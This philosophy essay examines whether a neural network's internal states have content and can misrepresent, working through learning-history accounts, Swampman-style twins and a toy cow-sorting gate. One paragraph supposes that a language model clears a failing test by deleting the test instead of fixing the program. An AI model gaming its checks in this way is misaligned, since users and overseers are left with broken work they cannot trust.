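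A state produced by random weights can still have a use. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the middle layers of a transformer at random values and trained only the vectors for its inputs and outputs. These models scored 100% on four tasks, including matching brackets and adding ten-digit numbers. Another of the four was adding two numbers and finding the remainder after division by 199, and there the trained vectors for the numbers formed a circle. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output vectors, which is much like training a probe, the model got 47.9% of the training sums right but only 0.4% of new ones, roughly what guessing would give.

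The states in the frozen layers can have content under the present-use condition, since the network needs them to give correct answers. They can also have content under a learning-history account. Training didn't change the frozen weights, but it adjusted the input vectors so that those layers produced useful states, and the output vectors so that the network used those states. We therefore can't conclude from the random weights alone that the states had no history of recruitment.

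### Looking for a standard of error

When a goat opens the farmer's gate, the present-use condition correctly implies that h controls the motor, but not that anything has gone wrong.

Usher's theory does offer a standard, because it counts a state as wrong whenever the state occurs without the thing it carries most information about. Suppose the camera sees 200 animals and the gate opens for 100 of them: 95 cows, 4 goats, and a horse standing in front of a forked branch. The other 100 are ordinary horses, and the gate stays shut. The mutual information between h and each candidate is then

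| Candidate | Mutual information with h |
|---|---|
| Horn-shaped outline in the picture | 1.00 bit |
| Horned animal | 0.96 bits |
| Cow | 0.85 bits |

The statistics pick the outline as h's content, so h was correct for the goats and even for the horse. Usher could restrict the candidates to kinds of thing and exclude outlines, and then h's response to the branch would at least count as an error. But that restriction doesn't come from the statistics. Eliasmith raises a related difficulty for simple causal theories, which is that a person's "dog" state has causes ranging from light on the retina to the dog's ancestors, and we need a reason to choose the dog from among them.

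Sober, Shapiro and Roche point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that error is easy to allow for if content requires only a positive correlation, since a state can be correlated with cows and still occur without one. The disjunction problem remains, and to separate "cow" from "cow or goat" they consider when natural selection would favour one over the other. Selection is a fact about history, so someone who wants to leave out history can't use this part of their answer.

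The statistics also depend on where the network is used. Suppose the farmer sells the gate to a neighbour who keeps goats and horses but no cows. The weights don't change, but h now carries information about goats and none about cows. If current correlations fix the content, h is about goats from the first day, and opening for a goat is no longer an error. Unlike the retrained monkeys, the gate has learned nothing since its correlations changed.

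Information theory assumes that a source is ergodic, which means roughly that its long-run frequencies are stable, so we can treat them as probabilities. Isaac (2018) suggests that violations of this assumption could help explain misrepresentation. We could then say that h misrepresents goats as cows because the frequencies that gave it its content no longer hold. But we still need to explain why the first farm's frequencies set the standard rather than the second's, and the obvious explanation is that the gate learned on the first farm.

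If we take the standard from the gate's present task, and work out that task from what the gate does, the gate succeeds too easily. "Open for cows" fits 195 of the 200 cases, and "open for horn-shaped outlines" fits all of them. Sober and colleagues suggest comparing hypotheses about meaning with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a hypothesis for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable parameter. This would stop us from inventing a complicated task to match every quirk of the gate's behaviour, but it would still favour the outline hypothesis, which is as simple as the cow hypothesis and fits better.

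We could instead define the task by what the network's current users want, so that opening for a goat counts as a failure on the first farm. This is a good standard for deciding whether to repair the gate, and it needs no training records. It is less helpful for deciding what the network's internal states represent. As with the tank detector, h may have misrepresented the animal, or it may have correctly represented the outline and been wrongly connected to the output. The output is a failure under both descriptions, and altering h gives the same results under both.

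A system that checks its own work might not need a user to set the standard. A language model can test a program it has written and change the program when a test fails, so the failure affects what the model does next, whatever anybody wants from it. But the model can also remove the failure by deleting the test. If the only standard is the model's tendency to keep working until nothing fails, deleting the test meets it as well as fixing the program does.

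## Identical weights with different histories

Two networks with the same weights, running in the same surroundings, have the same present statistics. A probe detects the same features in both, and altering an activation has the same effect in each. But if the networks got their weights in different ways, then on a learning-history account their states can still have different contents. Many people see this as a reason to reject such accounts.

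### Lightning in the swamp

The best-known case is a story about a person, which Donald Davidson published in 1987 and Millikan (2014) quotes in *On Swampkinds*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, called the Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson thought the replica couldn't recognise his friends, since it had never met them, and didn't mean anything by the sounds it made.

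Coelho Mollo and Millière adapt the story to language models in a case they call Swamp LLM. One model goes through pre-training and post-training. Another has never processed any text, but its random starting weights happen to equal the trained model's final weights. They conclude that the untrained model's states aren't about anything. It has no causal connection with the world, and nothing in its past gave its states functions, so there is no principled way to say which of its outputs are successes.

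The untrained model wouldn't lack a connection for long. If someone types a question about Australia, the untrained model's activations will respond exactly as the trained model's do, because the arithmetic is the same. The verdict therefore depends mainly on the untrained model's lack of functions.

In their other case, Lucky Pre-Training, the second model has been pre-trained to predict text but has had no post-training. By chance, it ends up with the weights that the ordinary model reached only after post-training. If pre-training can give states functions that involve the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue, some of the lucky model's states have content. But the states that owe their content to preference training in the ordinary model have no such content in the lucky one. Both models could give the same false answer about a city, and perhaps only the ordinary model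 would have misrepresented it.

David Papineau has responded to Swampman by arguing that a theory of content needn't cover creatures that never occur. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, compares such a theory to the claim that water is H₂O, which isn't refuted by imagining another substance that behaves like water. The reply works well for Swamp LLM because its weights are so unlikely to arise by chance. If each of a hundred billion weights could take 256 equally likely values, the chance of getting them all right would be one in a number with about 240 billion digits.

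A lucky gate is much more likely. Suppose each of the farmer's three weights starts at a random multiple of 0.01 between 0 and 1. About one gate in a million will start at exactly 1, 0 and 1 and sort cows from horses without any training. If a factory tested its gates and sold only the ones that worked, the testing would be a kind of selection. But if a farmer bought the lucky gate untested, h would have no such history, and a theory of content for networks should still determine whether h is about cows.

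### The argument from identical outputs

These cases suggest an argument against history:

1. Networks with identical weights give the same outputs for the same inputs.
2. Their states differ in content if their histories differ.
3. So a difference in content makes no difference to the outputs.

*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark 2023) lists several critics who complain that historical theories leave content without causal or explanatory power. The twins vividly illustrate that complaint.

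The first premise is close to true. Language models often generate words partly at random, and different chips can round numbers differently, so the twins' replies might differ. But two models with the same history could differ for the same reasons. Further training wouldn't make the twins differ either, since the same examples in the same order would change their weights in the same way.

However, the premise is about outputs described as numbers or words. Shea thinks that content explains successes and failures. If both twins name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the trained model has failed at a function its training gave it, while Swamp LLM has not failed at anything. So on Shea's view, the twins' outputs differ in what content is supposed to explain. A critic could answer that this makes the explanation too easy, because it uses history both to define the failure and to explain it.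 Either model would equally mislead someone who wanted to know the capital.

People who think content depends only on present structure reject the second premise. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Two thermostats could have identical wiring even if an installer connected one to its heater and a freak lightning strike connected the other. Both would turn on their heaters when the room got cold, but we wouldn't conclude that the installer's work had no effect on the first heater.

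We can't learn the effect of training by comparing the twins, because the comparison holds the weights fixed. To find out whether the cows mattered, we should change the training, for instance by swapping the farmer's labels, and let the weights change with it.

The defender of history can therefore say that content explains something different, namely why a horned outline opens the gate at all. The trained gate opens for that outline partly because of the cows in its training, while the lucky gate does so by chance. So a history can explain an output even when something without that history would have produced the same output. This doesn't show that the explanation needs the content as well as the history.

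### When functions begin

Landau and Keren point out that it is hard to attribute any content to language models on a theory that bases content only on evolution. Shea's theory also counts learning, so a swamp system could acquire functions before it had any descendants. Shea accepts that it would have none when it first formed, but thinks it could gain some after a short period of feedback.

Shea imagines two machines that have been assembled by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly too far, so that objects glance off the edge of its hand. At first, nothing makes catching a success and missing a failure. If an accident altered Catcher so that it behaved like Misser, we couldn't say whether it had started to fail or to succeed at something else. But once feedback from catching objects has helped to maintain or adjust Catcher's behaviour, catching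 is one of its functions, and the same accident would make it fail.

This argument is only about simple systems, such as the parts of the brain that guide reaching. Shea allows that a swamp human's conscious thoughts might have content from the start.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, thinks a single act could be enough to give Swampman's states content. Swampman starts to wave a hand as if to shoo away a fly, and will keep waving only if there is one. Lalor argues that by the time Swampman is following the fly with his eyes, his states are about it. According to Lalor, Karen Neander takes a much stricter view, holding that a creature with no evolutionary history can only "replica-learn", however long it lives.

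Coelho Mollo and Millière side with Shea and say that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give Swamp LLM functions. The lucky gate complicates this claim. When the first cow arrives, the gate outputs exactly 1, so the error is 0 and no weight changes. Horses don't change the weights either. The farmer could train the gate for a year without any effect, so it is hard to see how the training could give h a function. A gate that started with w₁ at 0.9 would need a small correction and so would acquire a learning history. It would be strange if only this slightly worse gate came to represent cows.

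Weight decay, a common addition to training, would remove this oddity. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the lucky gate's w₁ would stay near 1 only because training on cows kept raising it. The correct outputs would then help explain why the connection persisted.

### Functions without a past

Some philosophers want Swampman's states to have content immediately, so they base functions on what a system is disposed to do now. Hundertmark discusses two such theories. According to Timothy Schroeder, a state has the function of matching some condition if a regulating system would correct the state when it didn't match. According to Bence Nanay, a state that guides action represents a cup's location, for example, if carrying information about that location would contribute to the organism's fitness.

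Hundertmark argues that theories like these face a dilemma, because what a system would do depends on its circumstances. An animal in a completely dark room can't use its eyes to correct its visual states. If its actual circumstances count, those states lose their content when the light goes out, and the animal can't even have a visual hallucination in the dark, which seems wrong. If we instead consider what the visual system would do in standard conditions, with enough light and healthy eyes, we need to know what makes those conditions standard. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that they are the conditions in which everything works as designed, and that design in living things depends on natural selection. The theory would then rely on history after all.

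The same problem arises if mud covers the gate's camera. It would be odd to say that h stops being about cows until somebody wipes the lens. But as with the gate the farmer sold to a neighbour, the obvious standard conditions are those in which the gate learned. Hundertmark leaves room for a theory that defines standard conditions without history, but such a theory may not be available.

Millikan raises a related difficulty about which possible situations count in deciding what Swampman is thinking of. Swampman would respond to Davidson's wife as if he recognised her, but he would respond the same way to a convincing lookalike. To say that he is thinking of the wife, we have to exclude the encounter with the lookalike, and Millikan finds no principled way to do this without appealing to the past.

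*Teleosemantics & Swampman* presents the matter more as a choice between two senses of "optimized". A state is "historically-optimized" if some process shaped it to match the world, and "structurally-optimized" if treating it as optimized predicts its structure well. The structural sense gives Swampman thoughts, but it also gives meaning to "1+1=2" when drifting gas particles briefly spell it out by chance. Someone who only wants to predict what a network will do may accept that. But the structural sense can't explain how the network got its weights, because it applies equally to a network that got them by chance.

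### Copies of a trained file

When a company deploys a language model, it usually copies the same file of weights to many computers. The copies get their weights from the file and do no learning themselves. If each copy is a separate individual, its relation to the original is much like a moth's relation to its ancestors. Dretske denied that what a state indicated in a moth's ancestors explains that moth's behaviour, so by the same reasoning the copy's states would lack learned content. Dretske's account would then explain little about the models people use, since these are nearly always copies.

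But a copy isn't obviously a new individual. Engineers often train one network on many chips at once. Each chip holds a copy of the weights and processes different examples, and the program combines the changes. If a chip fails, the engineers may restart from a saved copy. If copying always removed content, each restart would remove it, even though training continues from the same numbers. It seems better to treat the whole series of weights as the thing that learns. Deployment is then more like moving a trained rat to another box than breeding a new one.

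If bats had never hunted the moth's ancestors, different moths would probably have survived, and this one might never have been born. But different training examples would have given the same computer a model file with different numbers, so the training explains why the model on this computer works as it does, even if we count each copy as an individual.

On other theories, copies inherit functions more easily. Shea's account, for instance, also covers selection in ancestors. For Millikan, copying helps explain why members of a species are alike, and so why a student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one. Similarly, an engineer can test one copy of a model and expect the others to behave the same way because they came from the same file. Swamp LLM would pass the same tests by coincidence.

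Shea doesn't think this shows that content depends on history. Swampman would fall off a cliff just as Davidson would, and we could predict this without knowing where Swampman came from. Likewise, once an engineer has checked that Swamp LLM has the same weights as the trained model, its test results aren't surprising. Shea thinks history matters because content-based explanations rely on a pattern in which learning or selection goes together with reliable success, and a new swamp system doesn't fit that pattern.

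To build some models that process images, engineers attach an image-processing network to a language model and train a connection between them, while keeping the language model's weights frozen. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the combined model inherits any content that the language model's states already had. The new connection has a separate history, because training shaped it to turn images into vectors that the language model could use.

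### Weights written by hand

A language model can now write a useful network without training it. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to repeat a study in which the language model GPT-6 Astra had written and repaired small networks. Given the rules of Go on a nine-by-nine board, Claude wrote a network with 1.48 million weights without ever running it. The network won 85 to 94% of 128 games against each of three fairly weak opponents trained by reinforcement learning. Claude also wrote networks for simpler control tasks, all of which used textbook methods.

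In these cases, no training example changed the network's weights. A unit might still indicate something about the board and affect the next move for that reason, but only because Claude chose the weights accordingly. Claude's choice is like the engineer's choice of a metal strip for a thermostat, except that Claude is itself a trained network. The Go network's functions can come from Claude's representations only if Claude has any. If it doesn't, the functions might have to come from the people who wrote the textbooks or from Kundu, who set the task.

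Correlations can still affect such weights indirectly. The networks for Atari games received the console's memory as input, and Kundu notes that published lists of which part of the memory holds which object's position turned out to matter. If Claude relied on such a list, the correlation between a number in memory and the ball's position helped determine the weights, but only because people had discovered the correlation and written it down.

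Feedback and editing can give a network's weights mixed histories. In some of Kundu's experiments, Claude could test its network in 5 or 25 batches of trial runs. If Claude kept a change because the score improved, that change had a brief history of selection. Claude also edited a trained network that had never driven a virtual car up a hill, and the edited network succeeded in all 1,024 trials. Some of its weights came from training and others from Claude, so its states may have acquired their functions in different ways.

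A compiler can also turn an ordinary program into a network's weights by fixed rules. Unlike with h, the programmer may then have decided what each unit should stand for, including units in the middle of the network.

### Masked, distilled and merged networks

Engineers can also leave a network's weights at random values and use training only to choose which connections to keep. Suppose three connections run from the horn detector to h, with fixed weights of 0.7, 0.3 and −0.4, and three from the mane detector, with fixed weights of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5. The weight from h to the output is 1. Loss is lowest when training keeps the 0.7 and 0.3 connections and removes the other four. Then h is 1 for a cow and 0 for a horse, as in the ordinary trained gate.

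The cows and horses had no effect on the value of any weight, but they explain which connections remain. This masked gate fits Dretske's idea of recruitment better than the original gate, because each connection already carried a signal about horns or manes before training kept or removed it. It is also a clear case of differential retention, which Justin Garson considers enough for a function.

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Suppose the farmer uses the old gate to label pictures for training a new one, and some of the pictures show goats. The old gate labels the goats 1, so the new gate is trained to let them in. If the new gate also ends up with weights of 1, 0 and 1, it will be identical to a direct copy of the old gate. But letting in a goat would be a success by the standard used to train the new gate, whereas it would be a mistake for the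 copy if the copy inherits the old gate's function of indicating cows.

The teacher labelled every goat 1, so the goat labels aren't occasional errors that training would average out. The teacher's labels explain the student's weights better than the facts about which animals are cows. This is a reason to doubt that the goat is a mistake for the student too, even though the student's labels trace back to the cows that shaped the teacher. The owl experiments are a more extreme case, since the teacher's lists of numbers had nothing to do with owls.

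Merging combines the weights of existing networks, often by averaging them. It can fail even when the networks do the same job. A gate with weights of −1, 0 and −1 opens for the same animals as one with weights of 1, 0 and 1, but averaging the two gives a gate whose weights are all zero, which never opens. Engineers therefore often merge models fine-tuned from the same earlier model, which tend to have more compatible weights.

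Suppose another farmer has trained a gate for horses, with weights of 0, 1 and 1. Averaging its weights with the cow gate's gives ½, ½ and 1, so the merged gate outputs ½ for either animal. Lowering the motor's threshold to 0.4 makes the gate let in both. Cows explain its connection from the horn detector and horses explain its connection from the mane detector, but neither original gate ever reduced its loss by responding to both animals. The connections may keep the functions they had before the merger, but it is doubtful that h has acquired the function of indicating a cow or a horse. If the farmers tried several mergers and kept this one because it let in both animals, the combination would have its own history of selection.

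## Whether content or only past correlation explains the output

Some states have a history simple enough to give them a fairly clear content, such as a horn detector that training connected to a gate for cows. It is a further question whether that content explains anything the gate does. Dretske thought it would, and his reasoning comes down to a short argument:

1. C came to cause M because C indicated F.
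2. For C to have the content F is for learning to have recruited it in this way.
3. So C's having the content F explains why C causes M.

In the gate, C is a high value of h, M is the opening of the gate, and F is the presence of a cow. Dretske still defended the conclusion in 2004, arguing in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* that facts about representation can be structuring causes of behavior even though biological events trigger it. But a critic can accept both premises and reject the conclusion.

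### A state that already has the job

According to the second premise, C has its content only once learning has recruited it, and by then C already causes M. Ludwig argues that the content therefore can't explain why C causes M, and that C causes M because it indicated F during the learning. Similarly, a runner wins a race because she runs fastest. Being the winner can't explain why she won, because it is a result of winning.

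Ludwig also puts the definition of content back into Dretske's explanation. "C causes M because C has the content F" then becomes

C causes M because (C causes some movement because C indicated F).

Whatever explains why C causes M should also explain why C causes some movement or other. So the fact in brackets would have to explain part of itself, which Ludwig calls nonsense. He adds that no fact about what explains something ever explains anything itself. That seems too strong, since the fact that a bridge fell because of a bad weld can explain why the welder lost his licence, though it can't explain why the bridge fell. Dretske could shorten the definition so that C has the content F whenever C indicated F. The explanation would then make sense, but almost everything that has existed for a while, including tree stumps, would have content.

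Baker (1991), in *Dretske on the explanatory role of belief*, accused Dretske of arguing in a circle. As Richardson sets out the charge, Dretske has to say both that a state has meaning because of its structuring role in behaviour and that it has this role because of its meaning. The circle is easy to miss because Dretske sometimes writes that a state indicates something when his theory requires the state to have the function of indicating it.

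In *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010), Jaegwon Kim raises the more general problem that anyone who thinks minds are real must explain how mental states can cause anything. He also doubts that one event can have two complete and independent explanations. Dretske hoped to avoid competing explanations by leaving triggering causes to neuroscience and giving content a structuring role. Ludwig replies that neuroscience can also explain how a brain came to be wired, and cites Kim for the general form of the problem.

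The same is true of networks. With the starting weights, the file of pictures and labels, and the training program, a patient person could work out every weight in the gate without knowing that any picture showed a cow. The arithmetic is as complete for the training as it is for tonight's output. The cows are an earlier part of the same causal chain, since the numbers in the file depend partly on the cows that stood in front of the camera. But h's being about cows is not an earlier part of that chain, because h acquired this content only through the training.

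### From content to co-instantiation

If content isn't the structuring cause, something else must be. Hofmann and Schulte (2014) look for that cause in three steps in *The structuring causes of behavior*. A simplified gate can illustrate these steps.

Suppose the gate has a single weight, w, from the detector of horn-shaped outlines straight to the output. The farmer has 100 pictures. An outline appears in 50 of them, and 45 of those 50 have the label 1. The detector's value is 1 when there is an outline and 0 otherwise, so pictures without an outline add nothing to the sum in the update formula. The change in w at each step is

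η × [45(1 − w) − 5w] / 100

The 45 pictures that have both an outline and the label 1 raise the weight, and the 5 that have an outline but not that label lower it. The two effects balance when w is 0.9.

Hofmann and Schulte argue that if meanings are to be structuring causes, Dretske must distinguish between them much more finely than seems reasonable. Suppose a second farmer has 50 pictures with outlines, 40 of them labeled 1, so that w settles at 0.8. We would naturally say that both detectors are about cows, but that shared meaning can't explain why one weight is 0.9 and the other is 0.8. A meaning that explained the weights would have to differ between the two farms.

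They then argue that even such finely divided meanings can't explain the output, because facts about information are better candidates. On Dretske's theory, meaning is information plus a history of recruitment. Nothing in the formula for w corresponds to that history, so the result would be the same whether or not we counted the detector as having acquired a function.

In the last step, Hofmann and Schulte conclude that the real structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation, meaning that the state and the feature occurred together on particular occasions. Information in Dretske's sense instead depends on a probability that holds in the local conditions, whether or not anyone takes pictures. Suppose that on a third farm only half of the animals with horn-shaped outlines are cows, but 45 of the 50 that the farmer happens to photograph are cows. If the labels are correct, the weight there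 is also 0.9. The formula sums over the pictures, so the probabilities on the farm can affect the weight only by affecting the pictures.

Gradient descent therefore seems to support Hofmann and Schulte, but a list of occasions isn't the best explanation of the weight either. If 90 of 100 pictures with outlines had the label 1, w would still settle at 0.9, and it wouldn't matter which cows were in them. What matters is the proportion. This is a figure of the kind Dretske used, the share of a state's occurrences that came with the feature, except that it is a share of the training pictures. Other measures of information fit less well. If 30 of the pictures without an outline showed hornless cows, also labelled 1, the mutual information between detector and label would fall from 0.76 bits to 0.09. Yet w would still settle at 0.9. (In a larger network, those pictures would probably change other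 weights, and through them this one.)

The probabilities on a farm also explain why its pictures turned out as they did. On the third farm, the chance of getting at least 45 cows in 50 random pictures of animals with outlines is about one in 475 million. On a farm where nine in ten such animals are cows, 45 is the most likely number. So facts about information can explain the weight as earlier causes. This makes the last step less damaging to Dretske than the one before it, because information existed before the recruitment and could help cause it, whereas content did not yet exist.

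### Content as a pointer to the cause

When Ludwig presented an earlier version of the objection at a conference in 1991, Dretske replied that representational properties are relevant to explanation because they point to the properties that did the causing. An engineer who knew that h is about cows would then know what to look for in the training data. "h is about cows" is more informative than "h correlated with cows" because h may also have correlated with grass, daylight and the farmer's working hours, and the statement about content identifies the correlation that made the difference.

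Ludwig objects that this concedes too much, because it makes reasons neither causes of behaviour nor causally relevant to it. He also asks why we don't just mention the past correlation, if that is all content does.

One reason might be that the past is too complicated to describe in full. Lillicrap and Kording point out that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go or recognising objects. They conclude that, for now, we understand a network best through its learning rule, architecture and loss, which fit on a few pages. An engineer can also use these to build a different network, whereas a finished set of weights is useful for little except the task it already performs.

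The learning rule, architecture and loss are the same for a gate that lets in cows and one that lets in horses, so they can't explain why the first lets in cows. That depends on the training examples. Lillicrap and Kording note that one person could read a large set of images and labels out to another without giving them any useful grasp of the whole. A statement of a state's content can then serve as a very short summary of what mattered in the examples for that state.

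Shea discusses an idea from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit that makes the pointer view more attractive. A square peg won't fit into a round hole of the same area. Its squareness explains this, even if only the particular bits of wood that touch the rim cause it to stick, because a square peg was bound to get stuck somewhere. Similarly, we could learn from "h is about cows" that something in training tied h to cows, without learning which pictures did it. Shea adds that we shouldn't be too quick to deny that content causes anything. If only the underlying physical details were ever causes, then neurons and molecules wouldn't cause anything either, and only whatever is most fundamental would.

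The pointer view gives content a legitimate role in explanation, which may be enough for engineers, but it does not give content the causal relevance that Dretske demanded.

### Content acquired early in training

Richardson accepts that Baker's circle is real and tries to break it by giving states their content before they control any behaviour. Newborn humans have far more connections between neurons than they will keep, and the nervous system gradually eliminates those that carry no sensory signals. On Richardson's view, an indicator in such a system has a "standby function", meaning the system keeps it because the information it carries might be needed. A sloth repeatedly startled by tree frogs could have an indicator of tree frogs without ever doing anything about them. If learning later connected this indicator to a movement, the indicator would already have content, which could help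 explain the connection.

Language models may fit this proposal, since post-training draws on states that pre-training has built. A state might acquire its content in pre-training, and that content might help explain what happens to the state in post-training.

To see whether the content makes a difference, suppose the farmer adds a bell to the trained gate and trains it to ring for cows. A new weight, u, connects h to the bell and starts at 0. When the first cow arrives, h is 1 and the error is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, u rises to 0.1. If the farmer does the same with the lucky gate, which got its weights by chance, u also rises to 0.1, because the update depends only on the value of h and the error, not on whether h already had a function.

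The earlier training explains why the trained gate had a useful state for the bell to use. Ludwig could reply that the correlations during that training explain this well enough. Richardson's proposal needs a mechanism that responds both to what a state indicates and to the fact that it already does a job.

Engineers can build something close to such a mechanism, though ordinary gradient descent isn't one. Some methods for training a network on several tasks in turn keep a tally of how much each weight's past changes reduced the loss, and resist changes to the weights with the highest tallies. Although w₁ is 1 in both gates, it would have a high tally in the trained gate and none in the lucky one. If a new task then pushed w₁ down, the trained gate would be more likely than the lucky one to keep opening for cows. A weight's past usefulness would therefore affect what happened to it later.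 This is probably the best case for the view that functions themselves can be structuring causes. However, the tally records only that the changes reduced the loss and contains no information about cows.

### A role in each single act

Even if Dretske's explanation worked, it would explain why states of one type generally cause movements of a certain type, but it wouldn't give content a role in one particular event, the gate's opening tonight. Dretske accepted this limit. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, quotes his remark that an event without the meaning, "but otherwise the same, will have exactly the same effects". For example, a forged twenty-dollar bill buys as much as a genuine one because shopkeepers respond to how it looks. Lalor thinks Dretske conceded too much.

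Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, reports that this was a common criticism and tries to answer it with Dretske's own ideas. Figdor argues that the non-reductive approach behind Dretske's distinction between behaviour and movement can also apply to mental states, and that their content can then play a causal role on each occasion. In the gate example, representing a cow might be distinct from having a certain voltage in a chip, just as opening the gate is distinct from the turning of the motor.

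Content can differ from voltage without helping to explain the output. A soprano's plea differs from the sound of her voice, but only the sound breaks the glass. To explain the output, content would have to contribute something that the voltage doesn't when the network runs, and networks with identical weights but different training histories make it hard to see what that could be.

Lalor describes a more modest defence by the philosopher Colin Allen. A forged bill works only because most bills are genuine. If they weren't, shopkeepers would stop accepting bills. Similarly, h can open the gate for a goat only because its high values usually went with cows during training. If they had mostly gone with goats labelled 0, h would have lost its control over the motor. So a wrong state has its effect because similar states were right on many occasions. But those occasions are in the past. Shopkeepers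 would react if forgeries became common, but a gate with fixed weights would keep opening for goats.

The relevant content may instead belong to the connections, not the activations. *Structural Content* (2022) describes content carried in the connections that a system acquires through learning. An agent doesn't use this content explicitly in its reasoning, but the physical state that carries it helps to cause what the agent does. In the gate, the weight v might have a content such as "open for cows". Since v exists before tonight's cow arrives and contributes to every opening, its content is at least carried by one of the causes of tonight's opening. But v contributes by being close to 1, so it still isn't clear that its content helps to cause the opening.

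Ludwig also doubts that everyday explanations of single acts are about learning. If we were convinced that a man had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain his actions by his reasons. People who say that a chatbot gave an answer because it knows some geography rarely have its training in mind either. A defender of Dretske could say that such explanations take a history for granted. The five-minute-old man counts against this, unless we are wrong to credit him with reasons.

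### Tasks that training never rewarded

Ludwig's other objection is that a belief can cause many kinds of behaviour that learning never rewarded. He argues that defining M as whatever the belief causes wouldn't help, because learning would then have nothing definite to recruit C for. He is also puzzled about how reinforcement could give C a flexible role that suits what C is about, since a reward works through stimuli that reach the system, regardless of which distant condition C indicates.

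The objection arises for a language model that uses one state in many tasks, but not for the gate, where h controls only one motor. Suppose training reinforced a model's state for Poland's currency because the state helped the model answer direct questions. A user then asks for a list of currencies to take on a trip, and the state helps produce the list, although no training example linked it to lists. The state's history with direct questions doesn't explain this new use.

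Gradient descent could train mechanisms that combine to produce outputs the model was never trained on. A model might have separate states for a country's capital, currency and language, and be able to give each fact in prose, in a list, in a rhyme or in French. That makes 12 combinations of fact and format, and training on six of them could cover every fact and every format. If the model learns one mechanism for selecting the fact and another for producing the format, the other six may work without any training on them. If one of those six is giving the currency in a list, the histories of the currency state and the list mechanism together explain that output.

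This shows how a simple learning rule could, in principle, give a state a flexible role. Because gradient descent adjusts the whole network at once, it can shape a state's effects in combination with other states. It won't always do so, and a network could learn the six trained combinations separately and fail on the rest. Ludwig is also right that the error signal is local. It consists of numbers inside a computer, which give the state a role that suits Poland's currency only because the training text reflected facts about that currency.

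Content seems more useful here than in the gate. Describing a state as being about Poland's currency helps us predict how the model will handle a request nobody has tried before, much more than describing it as a state that used to help the model answer direct questions. But someone who prefers to leave out history could make the same prediction from what the state correlates with now and how the rest of the network uses it.

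### Are these states only relays?

The philosopher William Ramsey doubts that states like h represent anything. One of his examples, which Shea discusses, is a rifle's firing pin. When a finger pulls the trigger, the pin shoots forward and sets off the cartridge. The pin's movement reliably correlates with the finger's, but we have no reason to say that the pin represents the finger. According to Rupert, Ramsey objects that the supposed representations in theories like Dretske's are also just relays, which pass an effect from one thing to another.

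Adding a function doesn't satisfy Ramsey. A gardener can plant a tree because it will reliably provide shade, and so use a dependable connection in nature without getting any information from the tree. In the gate, h passes the horn detector's value to the motor, and it is hard to see why being trained to do so should make h more than a relay.

Rupert replies that this reasoning would rule out far too much. Electrostatic forces help to explain how cells copy DNA, but they also act almost everywhere else. If relying on something so widespread made a concept illegitimate, biology would have to give up its concept of a nucleic acid. Whether a concept is legitimate depends on the larger organisation to which the widespread ingredient contributes. For mental representation, Rupert requires a system with intelligent behaviour and cognitive operations such as backpropagation. A state contributes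 to such a system by tracking what the behaviour is directed at.

In such an organisation, one detector can contribute to many different actions. Edge detectors in the visual system, for example, help a person see a table, and the person can then put a cup on it or push it against a door to keep out intruders. This makes an edge detector less like a firing pin than h is.

Rupert also explains how a good model of behaviour can include an error. A person might have a state that is usually active when an acquaintance called John is present. It helps the person greet John and hand him something he asked to borrow. One day the same state becomes active near a stranger called Tom, and the person says "Hi, John". We could make the state correct by saying it represents "John or Tom". That interpretation fits the greetings so far, but Rupert argues that it would probably predict new behaviour less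 well than "John" would, as statistical models usually do when they fit past data too closely.

Rupert's comparison with DNA shows that a relay can be part of something more, but it is doubtful that backpropagation turns a relay into a representation. The farmer could have trained the gate with random nudges instead, and it would be odd if h then didn't represent cows. An engineer could use backpropagation to tune a simple oven controller, which would still seem to be a relay. Backpropagation also stops when training ends, while h keeps passing its value to the motor. This last point isn't decisive, because Rupert allows that backpropagation may have mattered while the state was acquiring its role. Still, the variety of behaviour a state supports seems a better reason to call it a representation than the method used to set the weights.

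Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that states of both brains and artificial networks meet Ramsey's standard for representation. There are far more possible greyscale photographs with 1.5 million pixels and 256 levels per pixel than atoms in the universe, so no system could memorise a response to each. A system that copes with new pictures must therefore have internal states that reflect the structure of the world. This is a good argument that successful networks need states that carry information about the world, but Ramsey could accept that and still say that those states are relays.

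### What content explains if it doesn't explain movement

Shea agrees that saying the movement of a rifle's firing pin represents the finger would explain nothing, because it only relabels one step in the physical sequence from finger to trigger to pin to bullet. But in more complex systems, a description in terms of content can capture a pattern that a step-by-step physical description misses.

In one of Shea's main examples, a monkey is trained to choose whichever of two buckets holds more objects. A state in its brain correlates with the number of objects in a bucket, even though the sights and sounds that reveal this number vary widely. The monkey can also reach for the fuller bucket with many different movements. A physical description would treat each combination of sights and movements as a separate case, while a description that mentions the number of objects applies to all of them.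 Shea calls this bridging. Similarly, a teenager's thumb movements while playing a game on a phone look random to someone who can't see the screen.

The farmer's gate involves little bridging, but there is more in a large image classifier, where many different pixel patterns lead to the same state. "There is a cow" describes what those patterns have in common much better than a list of pixel values does.

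On Shea's account, correct representation characteristically explains why behaviour succeeds, and misrepresentation explains why it fails. If training gave a monkey the task of choosing the fuller bucket, a state that overestimates the number of objects in the emptier bucket can explain a wrong choice. Neuroscientists could still explain every muscle movement without referring to the buckets.

Explaining a failure by saying that a state was wrong is informative because failures can have other causes. Suppose the large classifier controls the gate, and one evening the gate opens for a horse. The state for cows may have been active, in which case it was wrong and helps to explain the failure. Or the state may have been correctly inactive while a fault in the motor opened the gate. If the state misrepresents the horse as a cow and the motor also jams, the gate stays shut as it should, but only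 by luck.

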